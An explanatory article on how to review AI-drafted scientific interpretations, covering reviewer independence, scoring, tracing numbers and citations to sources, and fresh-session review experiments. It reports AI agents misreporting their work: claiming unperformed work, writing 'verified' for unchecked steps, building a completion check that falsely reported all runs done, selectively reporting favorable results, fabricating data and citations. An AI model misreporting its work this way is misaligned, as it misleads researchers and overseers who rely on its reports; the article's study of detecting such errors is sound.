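# Checking AI-drafted scientific interpretations with independent reviewers

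## What an independent review of an AI-drafted claim is

In an independent review of an AI-drafted claim, a reviewer that took no part in the writing looks for errors in a passage that a language model wrote. The reviewer may be the same model in a new conversation, a different model, or a human expert. The passage is usually an interpretation, which is a statement of what a study's results mean rather than what the researchers measured. For example, a reader can accept the measurement that treated seedlings weighed 18% more than untreated ones but reject the interpretation that the treatment protects plants from drought.

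There is good reason to check papers that AI systems write on their own. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine AI agents write 135 papers. An automated judge failed 114 of them on an integrity check, most often because a paper claimed work that the agents never did or contradicted its own records.

### From results to a signed claim

An AI-drafted interpretation starts when a researcher gives a model results, such as tables, figures and log files, and asks for a discussion section. The researcher either pastes the results into a conversation or gives the model access to the folder that holds them. The model session that writes the text is the drafter. It chooses which result comes first, which comparison to report, which earlier work to cite and how broad the conclusion is. The finished text rarely shows that these choices were made. A person then reads the draft,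 edits it and signs it.

Sometimes the model does nearly all the work on a paper before a human signs it. In *vibe physics*, a guest post on the website of the AI company Anthropic, the Harvard physicist Schwartz describes a theoretical physics paper for which the company's model Claude performed the calculations, made the figures and prepared the manuscript. Schwartz directed the work through text prompts, checked the calculations, and declared himself "fully responsible" for the content.

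The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) has a written rule about that responsibility in its recommendations for medical journals, and it announced a new section on AI in January (ICMJE, 2026). Under ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, no AI system may appear as an author, and humans are "ultimately responsible" for the accuracy of what it generates. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* also requires every author to approve the final version and be accountable for all aspects of the work. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) calls for a named author to answer for each conclusion, even assuming that AI interprets results more accurately than people do.

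The person who signs an AI-drafted claim is responsible for its errors, but finding those errors is separate work. A statement of AI use can mention responsibility or checking without the other, so *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) uses separate labels for authors who describe their own contribution or their checks of the AI's output and for authors who formally accept responsibility. The person who signs also cannot rely on the AI's own assurance that it checked its work. Schwartz complains that Claude would write "verified" about steps it had not checked.

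### An invented example with four errors

Everything in this example is invented, including the paper that the draft cites. A laboratory wants to know whether seaweed extract helps tomato seedlings that get too little water. The main experiment has three groups: seedlings sprayed with the extract, seedlings sprayed with plain water, and seedlings left unsprayed. After four weeks the extract group weighs 18% more than the unsprayed group, and the plain-water group weighs 17% more. An earlier pilot run, with only a dozen plants, gave 31% for the extract. Both runs sit in the same folder. The drafter reads the folder and writes:

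> In the main experiment, drought-stressed tomato seedlings sprayed with seaweed extract weighed 31% more than unsprayed seedlings after four weeks. This agrees with Marsh and Odell (2021), who found that seaweed extract improves drought tolerance in tomato. Seaweed extract therefore protects crops against drought.

It reads well, and all three sentences are wrong.

The 31% is a real number from the files, but it comes from the wrong run, the pilot. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) lists similar errors, such as reporting a standard deviation as a mean, or the result of a single run as the average over several.

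The second error is a citation that does not support its sentence. In the example, Marsh and Odell are real researchers who studied seaweed extract, but they tested it on barley in salty soil and did not study drought or tomatoes.

The third error is that the paragraph leaves out the plain-water group. This group is a null control, a condition without the supposed cause. If the extract is what helps, seedlings that get only water should gain little or nothing, but they gained 17%. Wet leaves apparently explain nearly the whole effect.

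The last error is a causal claim broader than the data. The laboratory weighed young plants of one species for four weeks, but "protects crops against drought" also covers other species, open fields and harvests. This error would remain if the plain-water group had gained nothing, just as the omission would remain if somebody corrected 31% to 18%.

Reviewers need different materials to catch the four errors. To object to the last sentence, a reviewer needs only the paragraph and a description of the experiment. Checking the citation usually requires the cited paper, but not always. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) distinguishes citation errors that someone who knows the field could reject without opening the cited paper, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, from errors that can be found only by reading the cited text, such as a dropped condition or a changed number. To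 catch the number from the wrong run, a reviewer needs the run records, meaning the code, logs, data and result files behind a claim.

The omission is also awkward because a reviewer has no false sentence to point to. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) distinguishes omissions, which are information deleted from a paper, from mistakes inserted into it. A careful reviewer who has only the paragraph might ask whether the laboratory also sprayed some plants with plain water, but could not know that it did or what happened to those plants.

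### What makes a reviewer independent

People use "independent" for at least five conditions. Three are close to the dimensions that *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) sets out for reviews by language models.

One condition is that the reviewer has not seen the drafting conversation, because a reviewer who reads the drafter's reasoning may adopt its mistakes. A check by the same model meets this condition if it takes place in a new conversation (fresh-session review), but not if it takes place in the drafting conversation (same-session review). *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) includes the condition in its procedure for auditing AI-produced results, in which the auditor receives the original claims, the source and the final files, but never the reasoning of whoever produced the results.

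A reviewer can also be independent in the sense that it reviews the draft only once, with no memory of earlier rounds. Song calls this temporal independence. On a second pass, a reviewer that can see its first verdict may defend it, or may strain to find something new because it was asked to look again.

An independent reviewer should also not know what other reviewers concluded. Someone who has just read a colleague's all-clear is in a poor position to give a second opinion. Song's framework has a related condition, that the reviewer should not rank below the drafter, since a subordinate may defer.

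The reviewer can be a different model, usually from another developer. This is called a cross-model review. Song notes that using a model from a different developer does not guarantee different training data or unrelated errors.

Finally, the reviewer can gather its own evidence by opening the cited papers, reading the run records or repeating the analysis. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system in which a reviewer from another model family re-runs each study from its records. In one draft, the reviewer found much the same fault as in the seedling paragraph. The abstract presented an effect without qualification, although null controls had produced changes just as large.

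Eigner and colleagues point out that this kind of evidence is limited because a check certifies only what someone ran, and the claim as worded may be about something else. If the reviewer re-runs the pilot analysis and gets 31% again, the match confirms the pilot's arithmetic but doesn't support a claim about the main experiment.

Each condition can hold without the others, as some ordinary arrangements show.

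| Arrangement | Has not seen the drafting conversation | New to the draft | Does not know other reviewers' verdicts | Different model | Own evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafter checks its text in the same conversation | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Drafter checks it there a second time | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Same model, new conversation, text only | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Same model, new conversation, with run records | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
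| Different model, given the whole drafting conversation | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Different model, given the text and another reviewer's report | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

A researcher can easily make the mistake in the fifth row by pasting the entire chat into a rival company's model, which changes the model but keeps the drafter's reasoning. In Song's experiment, every reviewer from another developer also worked without the drafting conversation, so the design cannot show the effect of changing the model while the conversation stays in view.

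Withholding the drafter's reasoning is also different from withholding facts. Song separately varies whether the reviewer sees the original request, meaning the instructions the drafter worked from. A reviewer of the seedling paragraph could do without the request and the chat but would still need the weights of all three groups.

The same questions apply to people. A co-author who steered the drafting for a week has seen the whole conversation, however expert they are. In a human red-team pass, a person reads the draft to try to refute the claim rather than improve the text. The pass is more independent when that person has not seen the draft or the conversation before.

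### Scoring a review

An objection is a single error that a reviewer alleges, whether or not the error is real. Suppose a manuscript contains 20 known errors and a reviewer raises 16 objections. Eight are right, each about a different error. The other eight are false alarms, meaning that the reviewer objected to something correct.

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of known errors that the reviewer found: 8 of 20, or 40%. Precision is the share of objections that are right: 8 of 16, or 50%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

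F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 + 0.4) ≈ 0.44, or 44%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A reviewer who raises only one objection, and is right, has a precision of 100% and a detection rate of 5%. The ordinary average of those is 52.5%, which overstates how well the reviewer did, while F1 is just under 10%.

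F1 weights precision and recall equally, but they may not matter equally to the person using the review. An author about to publish a claim on which patients will depend would probably accept many false alarms to catch one more real error. Precision also depends on how many errors the text contains. In a flawless manuscript every objection is a false alarm, so a reviewer who raises one objection and a reviewer who raises thirty both have zero precision. Counting false alarms on correct text distinguishes the two reviewers.

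A published F1 score may not match the harmonic mean of the published average precision and average detection rate, because some experimenters, including Song, compute F1 for each review and then average the scores.

### Planted errors, shared misses and blind spots

Calculating a detection rate requires knowing the total number of errors. This is usually done by inserting errors on purpose, called planted errors, like the four in the seedling paragraph. Natural errors are those an author or drafter makes unintentionally, and nobody can be sure of having found them all.

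Planting errors makes the counting possible but makes the test less realistic. Litvak, who planted 100 errors in psychology papers, notes that it is unknown how they compare with the errors in real papers. Planting can also distort the measurement of precision. A manuscript with 20 planted errors may also contain natural ones, and if the scorer's list includes only the planted errors, a correct objection to a natural error counts as a false alarm. Song's scoring works this way. If 2 of the 8 "false alarms" in the numerical example were correct, the reviewer's true precision would be 10 of 16, or 62.5%, but the scorer would still report 50%.

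An error that both reviewers miss is a shared miss, whatever the reason. Some shared misses are expected even when the reviewers' misses are unrelated. For example, if the first reviewer misses 60% of the 20 errors and the second misses 50%, both will miss about 30%, or 6 errors. A count well above 6 suggests a common cause, but the cause need not lie in the reviewers. Some errors are hard for anyone to find, and others are in files that neither reviewer received. Two excellent reviewers who have only the seedling paragraph will both fail to report the plain-water result.

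A shared blind spot is a more specific thing: a weakness common to drafter and reviewer that leads the drafter to commit an error and the reviewer to overlook it. Say the drafter left out the plain-water group because it took "control" to mean the unsprayed plants and nothing else. A reviewer with the complete records who reads the word the same way will approve the paragraph. Eigner and colleagues make the general point that two systems which misread a claim in the same way will agree, and that their agreement is then no evidence that either has checked what the author meant. (Song uses "blind spot" differently, for defects that one reviewing model misses and another catches.)

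Schwartz reports what may be a real case of a shared blind spot. He had models from OpenAI and Google check Claude's calculations, and he still found places where all three had missed some terms. His impression was that none of the three could correctly apply MS-bar subtraction, a standard procedure in the field. That suggests a blind spot behind the missed terms, but it is one physicist's impression from one project.

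Planted errors can show how often two reviewers miss the same mistake, but they are poorly suited to showing whether a reviewer shares the drafter's blind spots. A shared blind spot begins with a mistake the drafter makes unprompted, so an experimenter has to collect these natural mistakes and check whether the reviewer overlooks them.

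## Tracing each number and citation to its source

A review of an AI-drafted interpretation should begin by checking the facts it rests on. Arguing over whether a 31% gain shows that seaweed extract protects tomatoes is pointless if the gain was really 18%. Comparing a number with its source file also takes less judgment than weighing an argument, and a program can do part of it.

The reviewer starts by listing every claim in the draft that needs a source: each number, each statement about what the researchers did, and each citation. The reviewer then compares each claim with the record or paper that should support it. The reviewer chooses that source by what the claim describes, because searching for a number can turup a match in the wrong record. Suppose the draft reports 31% for the main experiment, but that figure comes from the pilot run and the main experiment's result was 18%. A reviewer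 who searches the laboratory's folder for "31%" will find it in the pilot run and may mark the claim as correct, while one who opens the main experiment's results will see the error.

For the seedling paragraph, the first few lines of the list might look like this:

| Claim in the draft | Where the reviewer looks | What is there |
|---|---|---|
| In the main experiment, extract seedlings weighed 31% more than unsprayed ones | Weights from the main experiment | A gain of 18% |
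| The laboratory weighed them after four weeks | Dates in the main experiment's log | Four weeks |
| Marsh and Odell published on seaweed extract in 2021 | A catalog of publications | A real paper with those details |
| They found that the extract improves drought tolerance in tomato | The text of that paper | A study of barley in salty soil |

The table leaves out the draft's last sentence, about crops in general, because no single file or paper contains that conclusion. But a reviewer who opens the main experiment's weights will also find the plain-water group that the draft left out.

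### How often AI-written papers contradict their own records

*Into the Unknown*, the benchmark behind the 135 AI-written papers mentioned earlier, gives an idea of how often such claims fail. Lee and colleagues collected 15 open research problems from 10 scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories. Each problem follows up on a paper by the scientist who contributed it, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, and that scientist also set the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine AI agents, systems that can run code and work unattended for hours, received the original paper, its code and data, and a written task that stated all the conditions. They had no time limit and could return to unfinished work up to five times.

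OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then graded each paper four times against three sets of criteria, or gates. The first gate, integrity, tested whether the paper matched the code, logs and results behind it. The second, completeness, tested whether the agent had delivered everything the task required. The third applied the scientist's own standard for a successful follow-up. A criterion counted as met if the paper met it in at least three of the four gradings, and a paper passed a gate only if it met every criterion in that gate.

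Only 21 papers passed the integrity gate. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 4. Only one paper was complete, and none reached the scientist's standard, so none passed all three gates. The all-or-nothing rule is harsh, since a paper fails if it misses one criterion, but it explains only a little of the result. If papers had to meet only 90% of the integrity criteria, 31 would pass instead of 21, and the other six agents would still have none.

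Among the 114 papers that failed on integrity, the judge found a mismatch between paper and code in 90, numbers that contradicted the evidence in 85, and false claims of completed work in 68. Many papers had more than one of these faults.

The agents checked their work, but leniently. Lee and colleagues read the working records of 64 submissions and found 58 in which the agent treated a limited check as proof of something broader. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but its launch script included them at only one setting. The agent then wrote a completion check that took its list of runs from the launch script, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned runs had never been scheduled. A reviewer's list of claims therefore has to come from the draft and the plan, never from the records it will be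 compared with.

These results depend on one automated judge, which was grading papers written by its own model. Lee and colleagues also asked the scientists to assess some of the papers. The scientists agreed with the judge on all 41 points about whether a paper had followed its research direction, and on 83% of the major weaknesses that the criteria covered. This agreement is reassuring about the science, but the comparison did not test whether the judge was right about particular numbers.

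### Real numbers from the wrong place

*Beyond fabrication* goes through the same papers number by number. The judge failed papers on the criteria for agreement between paper and code 52% of the time, and on the criteria for traceable numbers 38% of the time. It failed them only 1% of the time on the criteria aimed at outright cheating, such as typing in a result by hand and presenting it as computed. A typical failing paper claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, or ten repeats where the agent had run nine.

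One member of the research team then labeled 256 numbers from 18 papers, and a second independently labeled 48 of them. Neither knew the results of an automatic check on the same numbers. Of the 256, 45 were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results. The annotators could trace 158 of these to the right source but not the other 53.

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 existed in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. That is 89%, but the sample deliberately included more of some kinds of number than others, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%. One paper reported that a method increased the number of quantum operations by a factor of 1.57, but in the files 1.57 was the number of seconds a step took. Another credited the proposed method with a score of 0.9992 that came from the baseline run.

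The other six numbers did not appear anywhere in the files. This does not prove that the agent invented them, because it may have computed a value without saving it or quoted one from earlier literature.

The four-in-five figure comes from one benchmark, and both annotators worked on the study. They gave the same label to 45 of the 48 numbers they both judged, although that count follows a review in which the first annotator corrected four labels that broke the written rules. When the first annotator labeled 20 numbers a second time, five labels changed, all toward "wrong source", so the study may have undercounted misattributed numbers.

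The obvious test of a reported number, checking whether it appears anywhere in the agent's files, catches few unsupported numbers. In *Beyond fabrication*, it accepted 87–95% of them. When the researchers altered reported values slightly so that they were certainly wrong, 88% still matched a value in the files. An agent's folder can hold many thousands of values, so most short decimals will match one by chance.

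### A program that looks for the right source

*Beyond fabrication* describes a program that tests whether a number comes from the result the sentence describes. It uses no language model, and works as follows:

1. **Collect the numbers.** The program takes every number from the paper that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. It also takes the surrounding words, or the row label, column header and caption if the number is in a table.
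2. **Collect the evidence.** It reads the values in machine-written result files, together with their labels. It ignores the paper itself, the code and the agent's notes, since a number in the agent's prose is no evidence that an experiment produced it.
3. **Match the values.** A stored value is a candidate if it rounds to the reported number at the precision the paper gives. The program discards candidates from bulk data, such as very long lists of raw values.
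4. **Score the context.** The program counts the words that the claim and the candidate's label have in common, and adjusts for length.
5. **Try decoys.** It repeats the matching and scoring with ten nearby false values. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593 in steps of 0.0002, leaving out 0.4583 itself.
6. **Decide.** It certifies the number if the best candidate scores at least 0.12 and no decoy does as well.

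The context score is:

score = shared words / (√(different words in claim and label together) × √(words in claim))

In one paper, an agent reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The program found 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", with a score of 0.38 that no decoy matched, and certified the number. Another sentence contained a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best candidate was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the program did not certify it. The annotators agreed with both decisions, judging the first number traceable and the second misattributed.

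The program could still make a mistake on the seedling paragraph. The sentence with the 31% contains 13 substantive words. Suppose the pilot's result is stored under the labels "pilot", "seedlings" and "extract". Two of those words appear in the sentence, and the sentence and label together have 14 different words, so the score is 2 / (√14 × √13) ≈ 0.15, which is above the threshold. If the files contain no decoy such as 29% or 33%, the program certifies the wrong number. It does not compare the sentence with the entry for the main experiment, because that entry holds 18%. A person who starts from the description of the experiment would catch this error.

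Such mistakes were uncommon. The program certified 85 of the 211 labeled results, and the annotators had traced 78 of those 85, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84–97%). The researchers fixed the threshold before anyone labeled a number, so they could not have tuned it to the answers. On papers set aside for a final test, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable.

The context score and the decoys guard against different errors. Adding the context score raised precision from 77% to 92%. Adding the decoys did not raise it further, but the program then certified 1.3% of deliberately false values, down from 18.9%. The decoys would therefore matter most if an agent invented its numbers.

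Because the program is this cautious, it certifies only about 23% of the results in a paper. The annotators had traced 80 of the 126 labeled results that it did not certify, so a reviewer who read "not verified" as "false" would usually be wrong. The program tends to miss a correct number when one sentence reports several results, which dilutes the word overlap, or when a grid of similar results lets the decoys score just as well. A person should look up the uncertified numbers.

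Drafters can make results easier to trace by storing them under descriptive labels and inserting them into the text automatically instead of retyping them. *Beyond fabrication* predicts that automatic insertion would have prevented most of the misattribution it found.

### Using a language model to trace numbers

A language model can make the comparison instead. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 the annotators' instructions, the passage containing each number, and the three stored values that matched it best. On 129 results not used to tune either method, the model recognized 91 of the 94 traceable numbers, while the program certified 51. Both had 89% precision.

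The model and the program had equal precision, but the model accepted many more numbers. Of the 53 unsupported numbers in the full set, it accepted 19 and the program accepted 7. All 19 were misattributed, the error a tracing check most needs to catch. The two work better together, since they were right 51 times out of 52 when both accepted a number. When the model accepted a number that the program had not certified, it was right 80% of the time. *Beyond fabrication* therefore recommends that the program certify what it can, a model sort the remaining numbers, and people make the final decision on those.

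Verdicts on whole papers are less stable. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the *Into the Unknown* papers using the original judge's instructions and criteria. It passed 12 on integrity, while the original judge passed 6. It passed seven that the original judge had failed and failed one that the original judge had passed. Nobody determined which judge was right about these eight papers. The judges also ran in different software with different access to files, so the model alone cannot be assumed to explain the gap. The "21 of 135" result is therefore specific to the original judge. Both judges found the fewest faults in the papers from OpenAI's agents, so the original judge's possible bias toward its own developer is unlikely to fully explain those agents' lead.

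A judge that checks only the most prominent numbers can also miss problems in the others. The original judge found that Claude Opus 5.5's papers met 90% of the integrity criteria and GPT-5.6 Sol's met 89%. Yet the tracing program could certify only 14% of the numbers in the Opus papers, compared with 63% in Sol's. Only two or three of the judge's criteria for each paper concerned traceable numbers. *Beyond fabrication* hypothesizes that Opus 5.5 reported its headline numbers correctly but that many of its other numbers were hard to trace. A reviewer who checks only the abstract and the main table would miss the same problem.

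### What the manuscript alone cannot show

Tracing a number to the right run is not enough if the drafter chose that run because it looked best. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested for this fault and three others: choosing favorable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, and misusing metrics. They tested two open-source systems that carry out research from idea to paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on a pattern-recognition task they invented so that it could not have been in the systems' training data.

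Both systems looked at the test results when choosing which experiments to report, and favored those with strong test results even when the training or validation results were weak. Both also occasionally made up datasets, or used only part of the data supplied, without mentioning it in the paper. Every number in such a paper might trace to a real run, because the problem is in the runs the paper leaves out, which appear only in the logs.

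Luo and colleagues then had a language model audit the systems' work for these faults, deciding each time whether a fault was present. With only the finished paper, the auditor was right 51% of the time, about the same as a coin toss. With the logs and code as well, its accuracy rose to 74% and its F1 rose from 0.48 to 0.75.

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as a 2026 publication and gives higher figures, 53.7% from the manuscript alone and 81.5% with the workflow files. These may come from a later version. In both sets of figures, an auditor with only the paper does little better than chance, and the files help a lot, but the auditor is still wrong in about a fifth to a quarter of cases. The test covered two systems and four faults, using cases the researchers constructed, so the exact percentages may not apply to other kinds of research.

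Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code for research that AI systems conduct autonomously. A researcher who asks for a private review can likewise give the reviewer the whole project folder, including the runs left out of the draft.

When the files are not available, a reviewer can still check whether the numbers in a paper are consistent with each other. *Beyond fabrication* mentions two older methods from psychology. One is statcheck, a program that recalculates p-values from the other statistics in a paper. When applied to roughly 250,000 p-values, it found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. The other is the GRIM test, which flags averages that are impossible for the sample size. For example, if ten people each give a whole-number rating, their average cannot be 3.47. Neither method can detect that a possible number came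 from the wrong run.

### References that do not exist

Citations need two checks. The first is whether the cited work exists, and in published papers the answer is increasingly often no.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues published an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), about one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023. That rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, roughly ten times the 2023 rate. NZ Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* reports that the audit checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers.

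CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* misreports a number from this audit. It says more than 4,000 papers contain fake citations, but that is the number of fake references. The article later gives the correct number of papers, nearly 3,000. Checking only whether "4,000" appears in the audit would not have caught this error.

The audit may have misjudged some references, because Topaz's team used AI to separate real fabrications from harmless discrepancies such as abbreviated titles. It also kept references that had a PubMed identifier, according to the extract in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, so it may have missed fabricated references without one. The rise in fabricated references coincides with the spread of AI writing tools, but the count cannot show where each one came from.

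Topaz told CBS News that an AI app he was using to polish one of his own papers inserted a fake citation, which got through several layers of peer review before an editor noticed it. Because even a request to improve the wording can add a reference, reviewers have to check the citations in the final text. They cannot judge a reference by how it looks, because fabricated ones are often correctly formatted and carry the names of real researchers.

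*CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates the search for the cited work. The system splits a reference into title, authors, year and identifiers, then searches scholarly catalogs such as Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex for the publication with the most similar title. If the catalogs return nothing suitable, it can search the web. A language model then compares the reference with the publication found and gives a score from 0 to 10. The model only has to compare two descriptions, so the check does not rely on its memory of whether the paper exists.

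The system uses fixed thresholds to turn the score into one of three labels. A reference that scores 7.25 or above is "exact". One that scores at least 1.25 but below 7.25 is a "minor" hallucination, meaning that the paper exists but some detail, such as the year or an author, is wrong. One that scores below 1.25 is a "major" hallucination, meaning that it matches no identifiable work. The system can also send suspicious cases to a second model, such as when a link leads to a real paper whose title does not match the reference.

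Khajavi and colleagues tested CiteCheck on 792 physics references. Roughly a third were real and correct, and another language model had corrupted or invented the rest. CiteCheck labeled 88.9% correctly, compared with 83.2% for the best general-purpose model, which could search the web and was given worked examples. Access to outside sources greatly helped the general-purpose models too. Without examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 70.1% of the time from memory and 81.6% of the time with web search.

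CiteCheck was best at detecting fully invented references, with an F1 of 98.3%. Its F1 was lower for small corruptions (81.7%), which are hard to distinguish from ordinary variations in formatting.

The test set contains a much higher proportion of fake references than the published literature. In the *Lancet* audit, about one reference in 24,000 was fabricated. At that rate, a checker that wrongly rejected one real reference in a thousand would raise about 24 false alarms for every fake. A fresh AI draft probably has a higher proportion of fakes than published papers, so there should be fewer false alarms per fake. An author should still look up a flagged reference before deleting it.

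### Real references that do not support the sentence

CiteCheck would pass the invented Marsh and Odell paper as "exact" because its authors, title and year are all correct. Khajavi and colleagues state that their system does not test whether a cited paper supports the claim. A person or a reviewing model has to read the paper to check that.

The reviewer traces a citation much like a number, by finding the passage in the cited paper that the draft seems to rely on and noting what the researchers studied, under what conditions, and what they found. The draft's citation of Marsh and Odell fails because their paper covers a different plant and a different kind of stress from those in the draft's claim. If the passage summarizes someone else's work, the reviewer must check the original.

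Unsupported citations may be much more common than invented ones. *Beyond fabrication* cites a 2023 audit by Liu, Zhang and Liang of commercial search engines that write answers with citations. The citations fully supported only about half of the sentences. The audit shows that text can be full of real references and still be poorly supported, but its figure is not an estimate for today's scientific drafts, because it comes from web answers written by systems that are now several years old.

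Topaz told CBS News that fake citations arise when an author makes a claim and then asks an AI for a reference to support it. The same request could just as easily produce a real paper on nearly the right subject. In both cases the author didn't draw the claim from the source, so deleting the bad reference leaves the claim unsupported. The author then has to find a paper that supports the claim or change the claim.

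## Reviewing in a fresh session

Once the numbers and citations in a draft have been traced to their sources, finding the remaining errors takes judgment. In the seedling paragraph, these errors are the missing plain-water group and the generalization from young tomato plants to crops in general. The model that wrote the draft is the most convenient reviewer for such errors, and opening a new conversation is the simplest way to make it more independent.

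### What a new conversation removes and what it keeps

A language model works only from its training and its context, the text of the current conversation. If a researcher asks for a review in the conversation where the model wrote the draft, the context includes the original request, the model's reasoning, every earlier version and anything else the researcher said. In a new conversation, the context includes only what the researcher pastes in.

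A fresh session leaves out the drafter's reasoning. If the drafter explained in the original session why it took "control" to mean only the unsprayed plants, the new reviewer doesn't see that explanation and has to choose the right comparison from the data. A fresh session also leaves out messages that show what the researcher hopes to find. A message such as "we're hoping this shows drought protection" reveals which verdict the researcher wants, and chat models tend to agree with their users.

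A new conversation is also much shorter. Song (2026) estimates in *Cross-Context Review* that drafting conversations routinely pass 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the text under review and the instructions take about 5,000. Song cites studies in which models became less reliable as their context grew and gave less weight to material in the middle of it.

A fresh session uses the same model weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. A model that learned a wrong definition will apply it in the next conversation too. If Claude can't apply MS-bar subtraction correctly, as Schwartz suspected, a second Claude conversation won't fix the calculation.

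### The same error as the model's words or the user's

Moving a draft to a new conversation also changes who the model is told wrote it. Chat models receive a conversation as text with markers that show who wrote each part. The draft is marked as the model's own words in the drafting conversation, but in a new one it is part of the user's message.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested how much this label matters. Tsui presented questions with wrong answers, such as 1 + 1 = 3, in two ways. In one, the wrong answer appeared as something the model had just written, and the model continued from there. In the other, the same words appeared in the user's message, and the model replied. If a model corrects the error only when it appears in the user's message, it can evidently produce the right answer.

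The test used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school math problems with an inserted reasoning error, and 448 problems with real mistakes from earlier model-written solutions. Tsui measured the gap between the two presentations as follows:

gap = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own / accuracy when the error is the user's)

A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error, but only 28% after its own, has a relative gap of 65%. The average gap was 64.5% across 14 open models that answer without first writing out a long chain of reasoning. It was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, two closed models from Anthropic.

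Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the model's wrong answer and let it continue. This shrank the gap by 89.3% on average, so the models could correct these errors but usually didn't start to without the prompt. With its reasoning mode off, the open model Qwen3-14B recovered from its own errors 12% of the time without "Wait" and 87% of the time with it, slightly more often than with its reasoning mode on (84%).

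Tsui traces the failure to training examples. In five common collections of example answers, the typical answer contained no correcting words such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the typical answer contained 30 in one collection and 170 in the other. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections cut its gap by 76%.

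Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a speculative mathematical account instead. In their theory, a model fails to correct its own error when the disturbance from that error does not shrink as the model keeps writing. But they concede that their formula for when "Wait" works is "vacuous" for such models, and they reproduce Tsui's result only with a value at which their theory predicts no gap.

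Reasoning models had a small gap in Tsui's tests, and sometimes a negative one, meaning they recovered slightly better from their own errors than from the user's. These models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on, date from 2025. A current model that reasons before it answers resembles them more than it resembles the 14 others, so there is little reason to expect a 64.5% gap from it.

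Even for older models, the 64.5% does not measure the benefit of a fresh-session review. In the half of the test where the error was the model's own, the model kept writing without being asked for a review. A researcher who types "please check this" in the drafting conversation already interrupts the model, perhaps much as "Wait" does.

Most of the errors also did not come from the model being tested. Tsui separately collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected in mathematics and factual questions, then showed each error to the model that had made it as if it came from an outside source. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these errors, which is a real gain, but they still missed roughly nine in ten.

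### An experiment on four kinds of review

Song's experiment is closer to what a researcher would do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean: ten of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. The same model then planted 150 errors, five in each piece: a factual error, a contradiction, a problem that would appear only in real use, a passage that readers could misunderstand, and an omission. One program counted Saturdays as business days.

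The model reviewed every piece in four ways, with three runs of each, for 360 reviews. A scoring program counted an objection as right if its location and wording matched a planted error closely enough. These are the corrected results:

| Review | What the reviewer sees | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | The drafting conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Same session, second pass | The drafting conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
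| Sub-agent in a new session | The original request and the draft | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Fresh session | The draft only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

The first version of *Cross-Context Review* reported a clearer result. It gave an F1 of 24.6% for the single same-session review and a significantly higher F1 for the fresh session (p = 0.008), and concluded that the improvement came from separating the conversations.

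Song later audited the records and found that, in one of the three same-session runs, 92% of the objections appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song could not confirm that these objections were the model's unedited output, so he or she dropped the run. Without it, the same-session F1 rose to 27.1%, and the fresh-session review's remaining lead of 1.5 percentage points was no longer significant (p = 0.26).

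The original test also used only the first of the three runs, which happened to be the fresh session's best. The fresh session scored 37.2%, 25.0% and 23.7%, and the same-session review scored 25.7% and 28.6% in the two runs that Song kept. The fresh session scored much higher in the first run and lower in the second, but Version 1 stated that its ranking held in all three.

The number of errors found in a fresh session varied widely between runs. With the same instructions, the session found 56 of the 150 errors in the first run, 37 in the second and 29 in the third. Someone who runs only one review can't tell whether it found relatively many of the errors or few.

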